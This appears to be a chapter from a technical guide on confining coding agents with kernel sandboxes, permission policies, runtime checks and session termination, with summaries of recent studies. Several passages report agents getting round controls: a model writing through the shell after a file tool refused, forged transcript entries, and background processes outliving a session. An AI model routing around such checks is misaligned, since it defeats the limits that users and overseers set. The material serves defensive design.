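Permission bits and access control lists are discretionary, which means that a file's owner, or any program that runs as the owner, can change them. If Alice makes README.md read-only and her agent runs under her account, the agent can make it writable again with `chmod`. A simple remedy is to make a different account the file's owner. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a 2026 guide, describes a benchmark that at first relied only on instructions telling agents not to write to its code repositories. After the repositories were transferred to a different operating-system account, the kernel refused the writes.

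Under mandatory access control, an administrator sets rules that ordinary users can't change. The kernel allows an access only if both these rules and the permission bits allow it.

SELinux, the mandatory access control system in Fedora, Red Hat Enterprise Linux and Android, gives every process and file a label that includes a type. The rule `allow agent_t project_t:file { read write };` lets processes of type `agent_t` read and write files of type `project_t`. The kernel denies any access that no rule allows. AppArmor, which Ubuntu uses, works with file paths instead. An administrator writes a profile for a program, containing lines such as `/home/alice/project/README.md rw,`, and the program can't open files that the profile omits. When the program starts another, the profile also determines whether the new program keeps the same profile, switches to another or runs without one.

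By default, neither SELinux nor AppArmor restricts a desktop agent much. Fedora runs people's sessions under the SELinux type `unconfined_t`, which the standard policy leaves almost unrestricted, and AppArmor doesn't restrict programs that have no profile. An administrator could write rules that keep agents from accessing login keys even when they run as Alice, and an agent could not undo these rules with `chmod`. But such rules are hard to fit to a single task, because SELinux treats all files of the same type alike and only an administrator can change the policy. Container software partly solves this by adding a different pair of category numbers to each container's label, so that containers of the same type can't read one another's files. An agent launcher could do the same for each run.

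### Process sandboxes

Coding agents mostly rely on sandboxes that a user can set up without an administrator. In 2025, OpenAI's Codex used Landlock and seccomp together on Linux, while Anthropic's Claude Code used bubblewrap. Both used Seatbelt on macOS. Windows has counterparts called AppContainer and MXC.

**Landlock** lets a Linux process restrict itself and its future children. As Salaün explains in *Landlock* (2026), the kernel's documentation, a launcher does this in four steps:

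1. It lists the kinds of operation it wants to control, such as reading, writing, creating and removing files. Landlock will deny all of these by default.
2. It adds rules that allow some of them on particular files or directory trees. For Alice's task, it might allow reading and executing under `/usr`, reading in the project directory, and writing to README.md.
3. It sets `no_new_privs`, which prevents the process from gaining privileges through set-user-ID programs. `sudo` will then not work, even if Alice has configured it to need no password.
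4. It calls `landlock_restrict_self` and starts the agent.

From then on, nothing removes the restriction. The process and its children can add further rulesets, and all of them have to allow an access. Files that the launcher opened before step 4 remain usable, so the launcher has to close any that the agent shouldn't have.

Landlock can't express exceptions. A ruleset permits an access if any rule on the file's path allows it, so a rule that opens Alice's home directory also opens `.ssh`, which holds her login keys. To keep `.ssh` closed, the launcher has to list every other directory separately. Network rules specify a port but not an address, so an agent with access to port 443, which encrypted websites use, can contact any such site. Salaün also lists system calls that Landlock can't yet restrict, including `chmod`. A sandboxed agent running as Alice could therefore make her keys readable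 to other accounts, even though it could not read them itself.

How much Landlock can enforce depends on the kernel version as well. For example, rules for UDP, one of the internet's two main transport protocols, arrived only in version 10 of its interface. The documentation recommends that programs skip any restrictions an older kernel doesn't support and continue. This is sensible for a media player, where Landlock is just extra protection, but if Alice has been promised a particular scope, the launcher should check the version and tell her if it can't enforce part of that scope.

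**seccomp** filters system calls by their number and the numerical values of their arguments. A file name reaches the kernel as the address of text in the program's memory, which the filter can't read. seccomp can therefore block `open` for every file but can't allow it for README.md alone. Sandboxes use it to block calls that an agent should never need, such as those for inspecting other processes, and some use it to prevent network connections. A filter takes effect when a process installs it and can't be removed. Child processes inherit it, and if there are several filters, the strictest result applies.

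**Namespaces** give a group of processes its own view of something that programs normally share, such as the file tree, the network or the list of running processes. The program bubblewrap uses them to start a command in a file tree containing only what its options add. The option `--ro-bind /usr /usr` adds the system's programs as read-only, and `--bind` adds a directory the agent may change. If Alice's keys aren't added, they have no path inside the sandbox. Unlike Landlock, bubblewrap can also allow access to the home directory but not to `.ssh`, by adding the home directory and then covering `.ssh` with an empty directory. However, it can't allow editing while forbidding deletion within a writable directory, and it can only allow all network access or none.

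An ordinary user usually needs a user namespace to set this up, and a process that creates one has all of root's privileges inside it. These privileges don't extend to the rest of the computer, but they let the process reach more of the kernel, where an undiscovered bug might help it escape. Version 12 of Landlock's interface can prevent a sandboxed process from creating namespaces.

**Seatbelt** is the sandbox in the macOS kernel. The command `sandbox-exec` starts a program under a profile with rules such as `(allow file-write* (subpath "/Users/alice/project"))`. Child processes run under the same profile. Profiles can mix "allow" and "deny" rules, so exceptions are easy to write. Like Landlock, Seatbelt can't allow or block websites by name. Apple has deprecated `sandbox-exec` and doesn't document the profile language for outside developers, so companies that build on it depend on behaviour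 that Apple could change.

| Mechanism | What the launcher declares | When it locks | What children inherit | What it can't express |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landlock | Operations on files and directories; ports | At `landlock_restrict_self` | All rules; they can add more | Exceptions within a directory; websites |
| seccomp | System calls and numerical arguments | When the process installs the filter | All filters; they can add more | File names |
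| Bubblewrap | Which files exist, and which are writable | When the command starts | The same view | Editing without deletion; websites |
| Seatbelt | Allowed and denied operations, by path or port | When the command starts | The same profile | Websites |

A sandbox can limit an agent to particular websites by blocking all connections except one to a proxy. The proxy is a program outside the sandbox that checks the destination of each request and forwards only those that are permitted.

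These limits can make agents less successful at their tasks. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested coding agents under operating-system restrictions on files, network and privileges. On tasks that were solvable under the strict policy, attempts succeeded 66.2 percent of the time when the system blocked nothing and 46.7 percent of the time when it blocked at least one action. This gap overstates the harm from blocking, because it arises partly from harder tasks, which lead agents to try more things and so to be blocked more often.

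Some refusals occur because two mechanisms set different limits. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports a system in which a rule checker approved each command before a sandbox ran it. The checker allowed writing to the workspace and a folder for temporary files, but the sandbox allowed it only in the session's working directory. The system failed to complete 6 of 54 harmless tasks, although the rule checker had not wrongly refused any of them. Anyone who combines two mechanisms from the table has to keep their definitions of the agent's scope consistent.

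### File rules and purposes

Suppose Alice asks her agent to "tidy my invoices". Before anyone can write a rule for this, someone has to decide which files are invoices, whether those in her downloads folder count, and whether tidying includes deleting duplicates. Even then, the available rules may not be precise enough. Landlock requires the same right for deleting a file as for renaming it, so an agent that may rename invoices can also delete them. Similarly, the right to write to a file covers both correcting a misspelt name and changing the amount due. Alice could work around these limits by having the agent work on a copy of the folder and comparing the result with the original.

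*SkillScope* (2026) notes that the same action can be legitimate in one task and excessive in another. A developer also cannot determine from an agent's code what it will need, because the agent chooses its commands as it runs.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, measured how often written rules for agents are specific enough to enforce. They collected the instruction files from 64 popular software projects and found 1,361 rules, of which 1,127 concerned something that software could observe, such as a command or a file's contents. Only 26.4 percent of these 1,127 rules could be enforced as written, such as "Never push to main directly." Another 64.2 percent required knowledge of the project. For example, a kernel cannot enforce "Never modify upstream source code" until someone lists the directories that contain such code. The remaining 9.4 percent, such as a ban on updating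 software packages without approval, depended on the current task. Programmers wrote these rules for programming tools, so requests like Alice's are probably even vaguer.

Researchers often avoid the problem by writing the policies themselves. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), which tests whether coding agents stay within bounds, configured a policy for each kind of task. In code generation, for instance, the agent could change only the target file. *AgentCap* (2026) based its policies on descriptions of the tools and tasks, and froze them before testing so that the results couldn't influence them. This is a fair way to test enforcement, but it wouldn't help Alice, who may give her agent twenty different tasks in a day and won't write a policy for each.

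Zheng and colleagues let the agent write rules for itself because it has the most information about the project and the task. An attacker might control the agent, so it can only add restrictions, not weaken rules that were loaded before it started. In one of their tests, a language model turned 38 project instructions into kernel rules. The rules detected 77.2 percent of violations but also interfered with 18 of 76 sequences of actions that complied with the instructions, almost always because a rule was too broad. After the model saw the missed violations and revised its rules once, detection rose to 94.7 percent. The test reused the same violations, so this figure overstates how well the revised rules would detect new ones.

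### Deriving permissions from a task

Alternatively, a separate component can read the user's request before the agent starts and predict what the task will need. If it grants too much access, an attacker who takes over the agent can use the extra access. If it grants too little, the task fails or the agent has to ask for more.

*Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) presents AuthBench, the closest test to Alice's case. In each of its 120 command-line tasks, a model receives the task and a view of the computer, and must produce a list of files with read, write and execute permissions for each. Leading models often left out permissions that the task required and granted others that it never used, some of them for sensitive files. More reasoning made each model more consistent in its own kind of error, either too broad or too tight. Models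 did better when they first went through the task step by step, listing everything they might need, and then reviewed each item. This increased success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8 percent for models that had been too strict, and made attacks less successful for every model tested.

Noyan worked with coarser permissions, such as reading a database or sending external email. Each of 600 requests at an invented company was labelled with which of 15 permissions it required. Noyan trained a small language model on 500 of the requests, then tested it and the general-purpose model Claude Haiku 4.5 on the other 100.

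| | Tasks with an unneeded permission | Tasks missing a needed permission |
|---|---|---|
| Small trained model | 23% | 21% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 11% |

Before the experiment, Noyan set a standard for real use, which included missing a needed permission in fewer than 10 percent of tasks. No configuration met the full standard. The predictions still removed much more risk than the job-based permissions that companies commonly use. Compared with granting all 15 permissions, and counting dangerous ones more heavily, limits for each department removed 27.9 percent of the exposure. Adding the small model's predictions raised this to 84.4 percent, but this figure also counts permissions that the model wrongly withheld. Much of the remaining risk came from the permission to read the database, which covered both harmless and confidential data. No classifier can correct that, and file rules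 have the same weakness when one directory contains both invoices and tax returns.

An agent that never misbehaves during a test may still have had far too much access. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, therefore measured permissions directly. For 97 harmless tasks from AgentDojo, a standard security test for agents, they generated thousands of tool calls, some that a task needed and many that it did not. They tested whether five protection systems would allow each call. In one task, the agent reads a landlord's letter and updates a standing order for rent, but the same tool with different arguments could redirect another payment to a thief.

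Their main measure, leakage, weights each unneeded call by the harm it could do:

leakage = weight of the unneeded calls allowed ÷ weight of all unneeded calls offered

A needless read of the user's own data has weight 1, and an irreversible payment has weight 27. A system that blocks ten such reads but allows one such payment would have a leakage of 27/37, or 73 percent.

Allowing the tools a task requires, with any arguments, gave 35.5 percent leakage. Four of the five systems, including Progent and AC4A, which have a model write a policy for each task, leaked 8 to 13 percent and allowed 61 to 96 percent of the calls a typical task needed. The best of the four on both measures leaked 8.1 percent and allowed every needed call in 82 of 92 tasks. The fifth system, Claude Code's automatic mode, leaked 30 percent but reduced the share of tasks completed by only 3.4 percentage points. A policy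 that Sharma and colleagues built from the known solutions leaked only 0.2 percent, so narrow permissions were possible for these tasks, but the systems did not produce them.

AC4A's leakage also varied across three runs on identical input, with rates of 11.1, 13.6 and 9.6 percent. An agent could therefore receive different permissions each time it makes the same request, so it is better to save the policy with the delegation record than to regenerate it during an investigation.

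Removing a derived permission can help show whether a task needs it. *Aletheia* (2026) runs a coding task twice from the same files, once with all the requested permissions and once without the one being tested, and applies the same tests to both results. If the second run also passes, the permission was probably unnecessary. Testing ten permissions takes eleven runs, or more if the agent's behaviour varies, so the method suits a nightly task better than one Alice will request only once.

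Training can make agents use less of the authority they are given. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), a trained model stayed within the authority it needed in all 1,020 attempts at unfamiliar kinds of task, compared with 689 for the original model. This would reduce accidents, but the sandbox still has to enforce the limit because attackers use prompt injection to try to override a model's trained behavior.

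An attacker can also target the component that derives the policy. Noyan acknowledges that a classifier will grant too much access if someone has tampered with the task description. It is safest to show the classifier only what Alice typed, before the agent has read any files. But "tidy my invoices" doesn't name her folders, and a classifier that searches her files to find them may read a stranger's instructions. A launcher can reduce this risk by giving the classifier file names without contents and by setting a fixed limit on access that no prediction can exceed, which would exclude her login keys.

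## Checks in the tool, the process and the kernel

A limit on an agent's scope works only if something checks the agent's actions against it. This check can happen in the prompt, the tool the model calls, the agent's runtime (the harness and the software around it), a sandbox around the process, or the kernel's ordinary permission checks. These places differ in the information available to a check and in how easily an action can bypass it.

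### One action at five points

Suppose Alice's agent is allowed to change only `README.md`. The agent runs `build.sh`, a project script that also overwrites `notes.txt`.

The prompt may include "Change only README.md", but the model may lack information about what the script does, or a hidden instruction may have led it to ignore the rule. The agent's file-editing tool may refuse every path except README.md, but the model used the `shell` tool instead. The runtime receives the `shell` call with the argument `./build.sh`, and has Alice's request and the conversation so far, but the command doesn't show which files the script will open. A sandbox such as Landlock or Seatbelt covers the script as well as the agent, so the kernel denies the script's attempt to open `notes.txt` for writing. Without a sandbox, the kernel opens the file because the process runs as Alice.

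Checks closer to the model work better when the harm depends on what an action means. If the agent sends an email through a mail tool, the tool has the recipient and the text, but the kernel can detect only a program sending encrypted data to a server it is allowed to contact. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives two more examples. A prompt injection inside a tool's reply is well-formed data, so it breaks no rule about system calls. The kernel also can't distinguish a permitted file write with sound content from one whose content comes from a note that an attacker planted in the agent's memory. The paper compares this limit to that of a network firewall, which can filter packets but can't recognise a malicious database command inside one.

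| Place | What the check sees | Checks every access? | Tamper-proof? | Verifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | All the text the model reads | No | No | No |
| Tool | Arguments of calls to that tool | Only through that tool | If the agent can't change its code or settings | If its rules are fixed |
| Runtime | All tool calls, the request and the conversation | Every tool call, but not what a program does once started | If the agent can't change its code or settings | If its rules are fixed |
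| Process sandbox | Files, ports and system calls of the agent and its child processes | Yes, for the operations it covers | Yes | The rules are, but the kernel is too large |
| Ordinary kernel permissions | User ID, file and operation | Yes | Not if the agent runs as the file's owner | The rules are, but the kernel is too large |

Li and colleagues applied Anderson's three criteria to eleven kinds of defence. Four work through the model's input, for example by putting rules in the agent's standing instructions or markers around untrusted text. None of the four is tamper-proof or verifiable, because the rules reach the model together with the text they should control. The other seven work outside the model, and all of them are tamper-proof and always invoked. Three of the seven are also fully verifiable: a rule language for agent actions, formally specified policies, and a sandbox on the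 host computer.

These grades are somewhat generous. Li and colleagues counted a defence as verifiable if someone can check its policy in advance. Anderson also wanted the enforcing code to be small enough to verify, and a sandbox that depends on the Linux or macOS kernel fails that test. Li and colleagues' experiments also confirmed that a check outside the model covers only the actions that pass through the check.

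### Agents compared with operating systems

Li and colleagues treat the agent as an operating system, whereas most researchers who apply operating-system ideas to agents treat it as an application that needs a better system beneath it. The agent divides the computer's files, processes and network connections among its tasks and sub-agents (agents that it starts itself), gives them access through a fixed set of tools, and keeps notes and settings between sessions. Li and colleagues then asked which of an operating system's protections the agent has.

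They took 116 mechanisms in 19 subsystems from standard textbooks and looked for the counterpart of each in the documentation and source code of five agents, and in research papers. Every mechanism received one of these verdicts:

| Verdict | Number | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic (carried over intact) | 11 | Works as it does in an operating system | Reading a file |
| Degraded | 26 | Exists, but its protection depends on the model or on a check that another path avoids | A path check in one tool |
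| Missing | 65 | Has no counterpart | A memory limit for each task |
| Mutated | 14 | Exists but behaves differently | A log that the agent can rewrite |

Nine of the 116 also have a fifth label, "novel", because they raise a problem that operating systems never had. For example, an attacker can make an agent waste tokens, the units of text in which model use is measured and billed. This uses up both computing capacity and the user's money.

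Of the eleven intact mechanisms, seven are ordinary functions and four are protections that work at the border between the agent and its host computer, as a sandbox does. Inside that border, the missing mechanisms include all six for limiting and measuring resource use, nine of the twelve for files and five of the six for networks. Li and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the two kinds of system developed. Operating-system developers added protections in response to specific threats and assume that a program may be hostile. Agent developers added similar functions in about three years and treated the model as a cooperative component.

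The host computer already has some of the mechanisms that agents lack, so 65 missing mechanisms aren't 65 separate dangers. Linux, for instance, can limit the memory of an agent and all its child processes. But that limit applies to the whole agent, so it can't stop one task from starving another of memory unless each task runs in a separate group of processes. The evidence behind the verdicts is uneven. Li and colleagues based 84 of them on their own analysis of documentation and design, and "missing" means only that they found no counterpart.

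### Thirteen experiments on three coding agents

Li and colleagues ran thirteen experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI to test verdicts that documentation couldn't settle. The experiments covered 25 of the mechanisms, and each run used a new container without internet access. In scripted runs, a program replaced the model and issued fixed tool calls, which showed whether the agent's software would block an action without relying on the model. In other runs, the same model, gpt-6.1-sol, controlled all three agents, normally five times for each test. The researchers judged results by the container's state because tools sometimes reported actions that had not happened.

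They also varied the permission mode. In the default and editing modes, Codex CLI relied on a kernel sandbox, while Claude Code relied on asking the user. "Bypass" mode turns these protections off.

| Subject | Result |
|---|---|
| 1. Writing outside the project folder | In bypass mode, only Gemini CLI's file tool refused. A shell command could write the file under all three agents. |
| 2. Contacting an internal server | The web tools of Claude Code and Gemini CLI checked the address. None of the agents checked it for shell commands. |
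| 3. Changing the agent's own settings | All three could do this in bypass mode, and Gemini CLI also in editing mode. |
| 4. A second model that reviews actions | When the reviewing model gave no usable answer, the agents blocked the action in all ten cases. |
| 5. Notes kept between sessions | All three agents loaded them as instructions. Text from a deleted note remained in the session transcript. |
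| 6. Resuming a session | The earlier permission mode did not carry over. A scheduled task did in Claude Code, but it did not run during the test. |
| 7. A file that changes while the agent works on it | Only Claude Code's file tool rejected a write based on an outdated copy. |
| 8. False dates | The agents ignored a date in a note in all 30 runs but accepted a time from a tool in all 15. |
| 9. The session transcript | Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite theirs in bypass mode. On resuming, all three loaded a forged entry as a message from the user. |
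| 10. Downloaded web content | It stayed in the transcript after the task in all 15 runs. |
| 11. Reading untrusted files | The researchers saw no isolated process dedicated to this in the two agents they tested. |
| 12. Tasks and sub-agents | Claude Code reported that it had stopped a task that was still running. Sub-agents could write wherever their parent could in all 45 runs. In Codex CLI, a sub-agent could forge the sender's name on its report. |
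| 13. Memory | No agent offered a memory limit. Under all three, a process could read another's environment variables, which often contain passwords. |

In the first experiment, Gemini CLI's file tool refused to write outside the project folder, even in bypass mode. But when the model was in control, it wrote the file through the shell in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had refused. Nobody had told it to get around the refusal. A model working on a task will often try another way when one is blocked, so a check in one tool may only change which tool it uses.

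In the fourth experiment, Codex CLI's review model approved all 30 harmless actions, and Claude Code's approved 14 of the 15 that reached it. Both reviewers read the text of the proposed action, which the agent writes, and Codex CLI's also read the agent's justification. An attacker who controls the agent can therefore write text aimed at the reviewer. Li and colleagues did not test this, so their results don't show how often it would work.

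In several tests, the model's behavior made up for a missing check. When another program changed a file during a task, the real model preserved that change in all 99 valid runs, usually by reading the file again. It also ignored false dates in notes because it looked up the time itself. This behavior makes accidents less likely, but a different model might not do the same.

Of the 25 mechanisms tested, 16 matched the earlier analysis and 7 worked in a more specific way than the documentation suggested. The other 2, stable task numbers and a way to tell who sent a message, moved from missing to degraded because both exist in a weak form. These results support the earlier analysis well, though Li and colleagues chose the mechanisms deliberately rather than at random. Five identical results are also compatible with a true rate as low as 57 percent. Many of the most serious results came from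 bypass mode, in which users have chosen to go without protection.

Li and colleagues would first add a log that the agent can't write to and a way to undo a task that fails halfway. Both require software outside the model.

### What a control has to change

An agent's settings may not show what it can actually do. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) defines authority as the power a system grants to perform operations or make binding decisions over protected resources. It measures authority by identifying which groups of principals could bring about each result, such as deleting a file outside the project folder. The principals are the user, the agent that carries out the work, and any model that reviews it.

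The important groups are those from which nobody can be removed. If the agent can delete the file alone, the smallest group is the agent. If the user has to approve, it is the agent and the user together. Chen and colleagues listed 599 possible results, including changes to files, credentials, networks and databases, and derived three measures:

- System authority is the share of the 599 results that some group can bring about.
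- Authority separation is the average size of the smallest group, over the results that are possible.
- Principal authority is a score for each principal. It earns 1 for a result that it can bring about alone, 1/2 if it needs one partner, 1/3 if it needs two, and 0 if it has no necessary part. The score is the average over all 599.

In Codex's "Ask for approval" mode, the agent can bring about 318 results alone and another 279 with the user. System authority is therefore 597/599, or 0.997. Separation is (318 × 1 + 279 × 2) / 597, or 1.467. The agent's own score is (318 + 279/2) / 599, or 0.764.

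Chen and colleagues examined 13 configurations of Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. These are some of them:

| Configuration | Possible results | Average group size | Agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, Ask for approval | 597 | 1.467 | 0.764 |
| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, Build | 537 | 1.000 | 0.896 |
| OpenCode, Plan | 537 | 1.000 | 0.896 |
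| Gemini CLI, Default | 552 | 1.857 | 0.527 |
| Gemini CLI, Default with model review | 552 | 2.837 | 0.338 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo | 552 | 1.013 | 0.916 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo with model review | 552 | 1.993 | 0.468 |

Codex's Full Access mode makes only two more results possible. Its main effect is to let the agent produce any of the possible results without anyone's approval. OpenCode's Plan mode blocks the normal editing tool but changes nothing by these measures, because the agent can still edit files through the shell or hand the work to a sub-agent. Gemini CLI's Plan mode also removes the shell, and the number of possible results falls from 552 to 76.

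Chen and colleagues use this to derive a rule for judging controls. A control makes a result impossible only if it closes every route to that result. It makes the result depend on another person's or model's agreement only if it adds that principal to every route that a smaller group could still use. Refusing an action in one tool achieves neither if the agent can get the same result through the shell.

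Chen and colleagues apply the rule to two kinds of control. Request mediation examines a single request, for example by looking for dangerous commands and sending them for approval. A resource boundary, such as a sandbox, limits what any program can reach once it has started. In both Codex and OpenCode, they found that an agent could write some commands in forms that the request check did not recognise. In Codex, the sandbox still blocked deletions outside the project folder, so the agent still needed approval for them. OpenCode had no sandbox around its shell, so the agent could delete those files without approval. This difference is strong evidence for placing a sandbox behind any check that reads commands. Chen and colleagues reported the problem to both developers in September 2026.

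The measures don't account for how likely or harmful a result is, so they count reading a harmless log the same as stealing a password. They also count a user who approves everything as a full participant. If the researchers missed a route, a system has more authority or needs fewer participants than the table shows.

### Policies for tools and for resources

A sandbox can't distinguish a harmless email from a harmful one, so agents that use email, calendars or payments also need rules based on what their actions mean. Progent attaches such rules to tools. According to *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026), a developer writes a policy that lists which tools the agent may call and with which arguments. A rule might let the agent email only colleagues. Ordinary software, not a model, checks each call against the policy, with the same result every time. Zhang reports that Progent can tighten its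 policy automatically during a task but needs approval to loosen it.

Such rules belong to one tool. If the agent can reach Alice's calendar through two tools and a browser, somebody has to write a separate rule for each. Sharma and Grossman's own system, AC4A, attaches permissions to resources instead. An application arranges its data as a tree. A calendar, for example, has years that contain months, which contain days. A permission combines a part of the tree with an action, such as reading June 2026. AC4A then handles a call in three steps:

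1. A function supplied by the application works out which permissions the call needs. A search for free days in June and July needs to read both months.
2. AC4A subtracts the permissions that the user has granted. If Alice has granted reading for June, July remains.
3. It allows the call only if nothing remains. Here it refuses, and its control panel shows Alice that July is missing.

The same permissions apply when the agent uses a browser. Before the agent receives a web page, AC4A covers the parts that the agent isn't allowed to see or click. It relies on a file that links parts of the page to resources. Anything the file doesn't mention stays visible, so protected information can appear without warning if a website changes its layout. Sharma and Grossman consider maintaining these mappings the most important practical limitation. AC4A also relies on the mappings being correct. If a calendar's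 function lists only January for a call that also reads half of February, AC4A will enforce the wrong limit. The system can't easily express conditions on amounts either, such as allowing purchases under $200.

Sharma and Grossman built AC4A and demonstrated it in a game of tic-tac-toe and in a flight booking that involved a calendar, a travel website and a payment wallet. It blocked each forbidden step they tried, but they didn't measure its performance over many tasks or attacks. In the *Ajar* tests described earlier, Progent and AC4A used policies written by a model, and they allowed some calls that the tasks didn't need and blocked some that were needed. A policy made from the known solutions leaked almost nothing. Since comparing calls with a policy is straightforward, this suggests that most of the loss of security and usefulness came from flaws in the written policies.

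### Agent libOS

Agent libOS combines several kinds of check in one runtime. Zhang built it as a layer between agents and the ordinary operating system, with its own processes, permissions and storage. An agent can gain new tools or write its own, but this doesn't expand what it may do with existing resources, because every tool has to use the runtime's basic operations, which contain the checks.

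For an operation to go ahead, all of the following must hold:

- Identity: the request comes from a running process that the runtime knows.
- Capability: the process holds a capability for this operation on this resource. The capability may have an expiry date or a limited number of uses, and an explicit prohibition overrides any permission.
- Task ceiling: the operation falls within the manifest for the current task, if somebody has set one.
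- Approval: a fixed policy allows the operation, or a person has approved it.
- Budget: the process and all its parent processes have enough left of whatever the operation uses, such as tool calls, bytes or processor time.
- Typed operation: the request uses one of the runtime's defined operations, which works out exactly which resource is involved before checking it.

If the operation sends data somewhere, a data-flow rule also applies. The runtime labels data by sensitivity and trustworthiness, and combined data keeps the strictest labels of its parts. A list that the model can't change sets the maximum sensitivity of data sent to each destination. In some cases a person can make a single exception for only that exact content and destination.

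Suppose Alice's agent has a capability for her whole project folder and another for uploading to the project's server. The task's ceiling allows uploads to that server but changes only to README.md. Alice approves every request the runtime shows her.

| Request | Capability | Ceiling | Approval | Budget | Data flow | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change README.md | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | allowed |
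| Change `notes.txt` | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | refused |
| Upload README.md | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | allowed |
| Upload customer data | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | refused |

The second request fails even though Alice approved it, because a request must meet every condition. This limits the damage when she approves something without reading it. Just before the runtime carries out an operation, it rechecks the conditions that may have changed, such as whether a capability has been withdrawn.

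Zhang tested Agent libOS on 33 scripted tasks, some of which included forbidden actions. It completed all 33 safely, with no unauthorised effects among the 119 it produced, and refused no permitted actions. A simple wrapper that passed on every tool call produced 29 effects, 20 of them unauthorised. A wrapper that asked for confirmation produced 64, again 20 of them unauthorised. A third wrapper, which allowed or blocked whole categories of tool, let through 20 unauthorised effects and refused 15 of 24 permitted actions.

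Zhang also removed parts of the full system one at a time. Without separate storage areas for each process, 2 of 121 effects were unauthorised. Without the rule that child processes receive reduced authority, 1 of 120 effects was unauthorised. Removing approval from the basic operations let no unauthorised effects through, so the other checks were enough in these tests.

The scripts show that the checks work as designed on the cases Zhang wrote, but the simple wrappers used for comparison were deliberately weak. There is less evidence from real models, with only 12 runs of one model across software maintenance, a browser task, research and data analysis. All 12 were safe and successful.

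Agent libOS also doesn't sandbox ordinary programs. If Alice allows the agent to run one, that program has the full authority of the account running the system, and the runtime doesn't monitor what it does next. Anyone who deploys Agent libOS would still need a separate process sandbox. Its trusted components include the Python interpreter, the database and the host operating system, which together are far too large to meet Anderson's third criterion.

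### AgentKernel and AOS

Zou and colleagues propose to close the gap between the request a runtime inspects and what a program then does. They criticise existing products, including Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, for running their checks in the same process as the agent. According to its own documentation, the toolkit doesn't provide kernel-level isolation. A check in the agent's process can inspect a tool's arguments but can't control a program that the tool starts.

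Their design, AgentKernel, would be a mandatory layer between agents and the ordinary kernel, with four parts. The first gives each agent a cryptographic identity and records who authorised it. The second labels and filters outside content before the model reads it. The third keeps those labels on whatever the agent stores in memory, so that the agent doesn't later treat text from an untrusted web page as fact. The fourth translates permission for a task into limits on system calls. It would enforce those limits through eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, checked programs inside the kernel, and by monitoring every process a tool starts.

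AOS also places new protections beneath the agent. Li and colleagues group it with systems such as AIOS and MemGPT, which treat the agent as an application and build an operating system for it. AgentKernel has the same basic arrangement, but it leaves files, devices and memory to the existing kernel and handles only what that kernel can't interpret. The grouping describes where AOS puts its protections and isn't evidence of how well they work.

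The case for AgentKernel also rests on argument. Zou and colleagues list as contributions a diagnosis of the problem, an architecture, a security analysis and a comparison with other systems, but no measurements. Agent libOS, by contrast, is working software with test results, although it covers less of what happens after a program starts. The least certain part of AgentKernel is how it would translate a task into system calls. To turn "tidy my invoices" into limits that a kernel can enforce, it would have to predict which files the task needs, and current models still make many mistakes in such predictions.

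## How an agent's authority ends

Suppose Alice's agent starts work on her diagram at 9:00. It runs under its own account, `drafter`, which is on README.md's access control list, and it has a credential (a secret that proves its right to access) for the project's server. This authority can end for four reasons, and the kernel handles each one differently.

| Reason | What sets it off | What the kernel must do |
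|---|---|---|
| The task finishes | A report from the launcher, since the kernel has no record of tasks | End the remaining processes and remove temporary permissions |
| Time runs out | A timer set when the agent started | The same, even if the agent is busy |
| Alice revokes access | Her command, perhaps for one file only | Block that access in every process that has it and leave the rest |
| The system stops the agent | A monitor or an administrator | Halt every process at once, without the agent's cooperation |

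An agent's authority can continue after its process exits. The kernel closes the process's files and frees its memory, but any programs it started keep running, and `drafter` stays on the access control list.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists further reasons to revoke access, including a leaked credential, a change of model and a detected prompt injection. It distinguishes suspending an agent from retiring it, and neither deletes the agent's records.

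### The login session as a model

Operating systems already manage one kind of temporary authority, the login session. On Linux systems that use systemd, a module registers a session when a user logs in, according to the manual page *pam_systemd(8)*. The module gives the session a number that stays unique until the computer restarts, usually the one that the audit system uses. It also puts the session in its own control group, a set of processes that the kernel manages together.

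Every program that Alice starts from the session inherits its control group, login ID and session number. Fedora's *KillUserProcesses=yes by default* points out that a program can detach from her terminal and continue in the background but stays in the control group. According to *loginctl(1)*, `loginctl list-sessions` lists the open sessions, `loginctl session-status` shows the state of one, and `loginctl terminate-session` kills all of a session's processes.

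An agent session could work the same way. The launcher would replace the login program, create the session, attach the delegation record and start the agent. Alice could then list her agents and close one without logging out. systemd already provides much of this. The command `systemd-run --scope` starts a program in its own group, and the setting `RuntimeMaxSec=600` ends the group after ten minutes. But *systemd.scope(5)* explains that such a group lasts as long as any process in it. The launcher therefore has to close the session when the task finishes, or one forgotten background program would keep it open.

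Login sessions are a poor model in one respect, because processes often keep running after logout. The systemd project's default is to kill a session's processes when the user logs out, according to *logind.conf(5)*. Arch Linux's *logind.conf(5)* gives the opposite default, and *Systemd Linger* (2026) reports that recent Debian releases also let processes continue. Letting them continue suits people who start a long job on a remote computer and disconnect.

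Each user also has a service manager, which runs background programs outside any session. A setting called lingering keeps the manager running after the user logs out. An agent that runs as Alice could use her service manager to start a program that keeps running after the agent's session closes. Agent sessions therefore need the stricter default, and the launcher has to block the agent's access to the service manager.

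### Freezing and killing a control group

Linux presents each control group as a directory of small files, described in the Linux kernel documentation's *Control Group v2*. Writing `1` to `cgroup.freeze` stops every process in the group and in any groups below it. This may take a moment, and the `frozen` value in `cgroup.events` changes to 1 when all of them have stopped. Writing `0` lets the processes continue. Freezing is invisible to the programs it affects, according to the older kernel documentation's *freezer subsystem*, whereas some programs notice and react to the ordinary signals for stopping and continuing.

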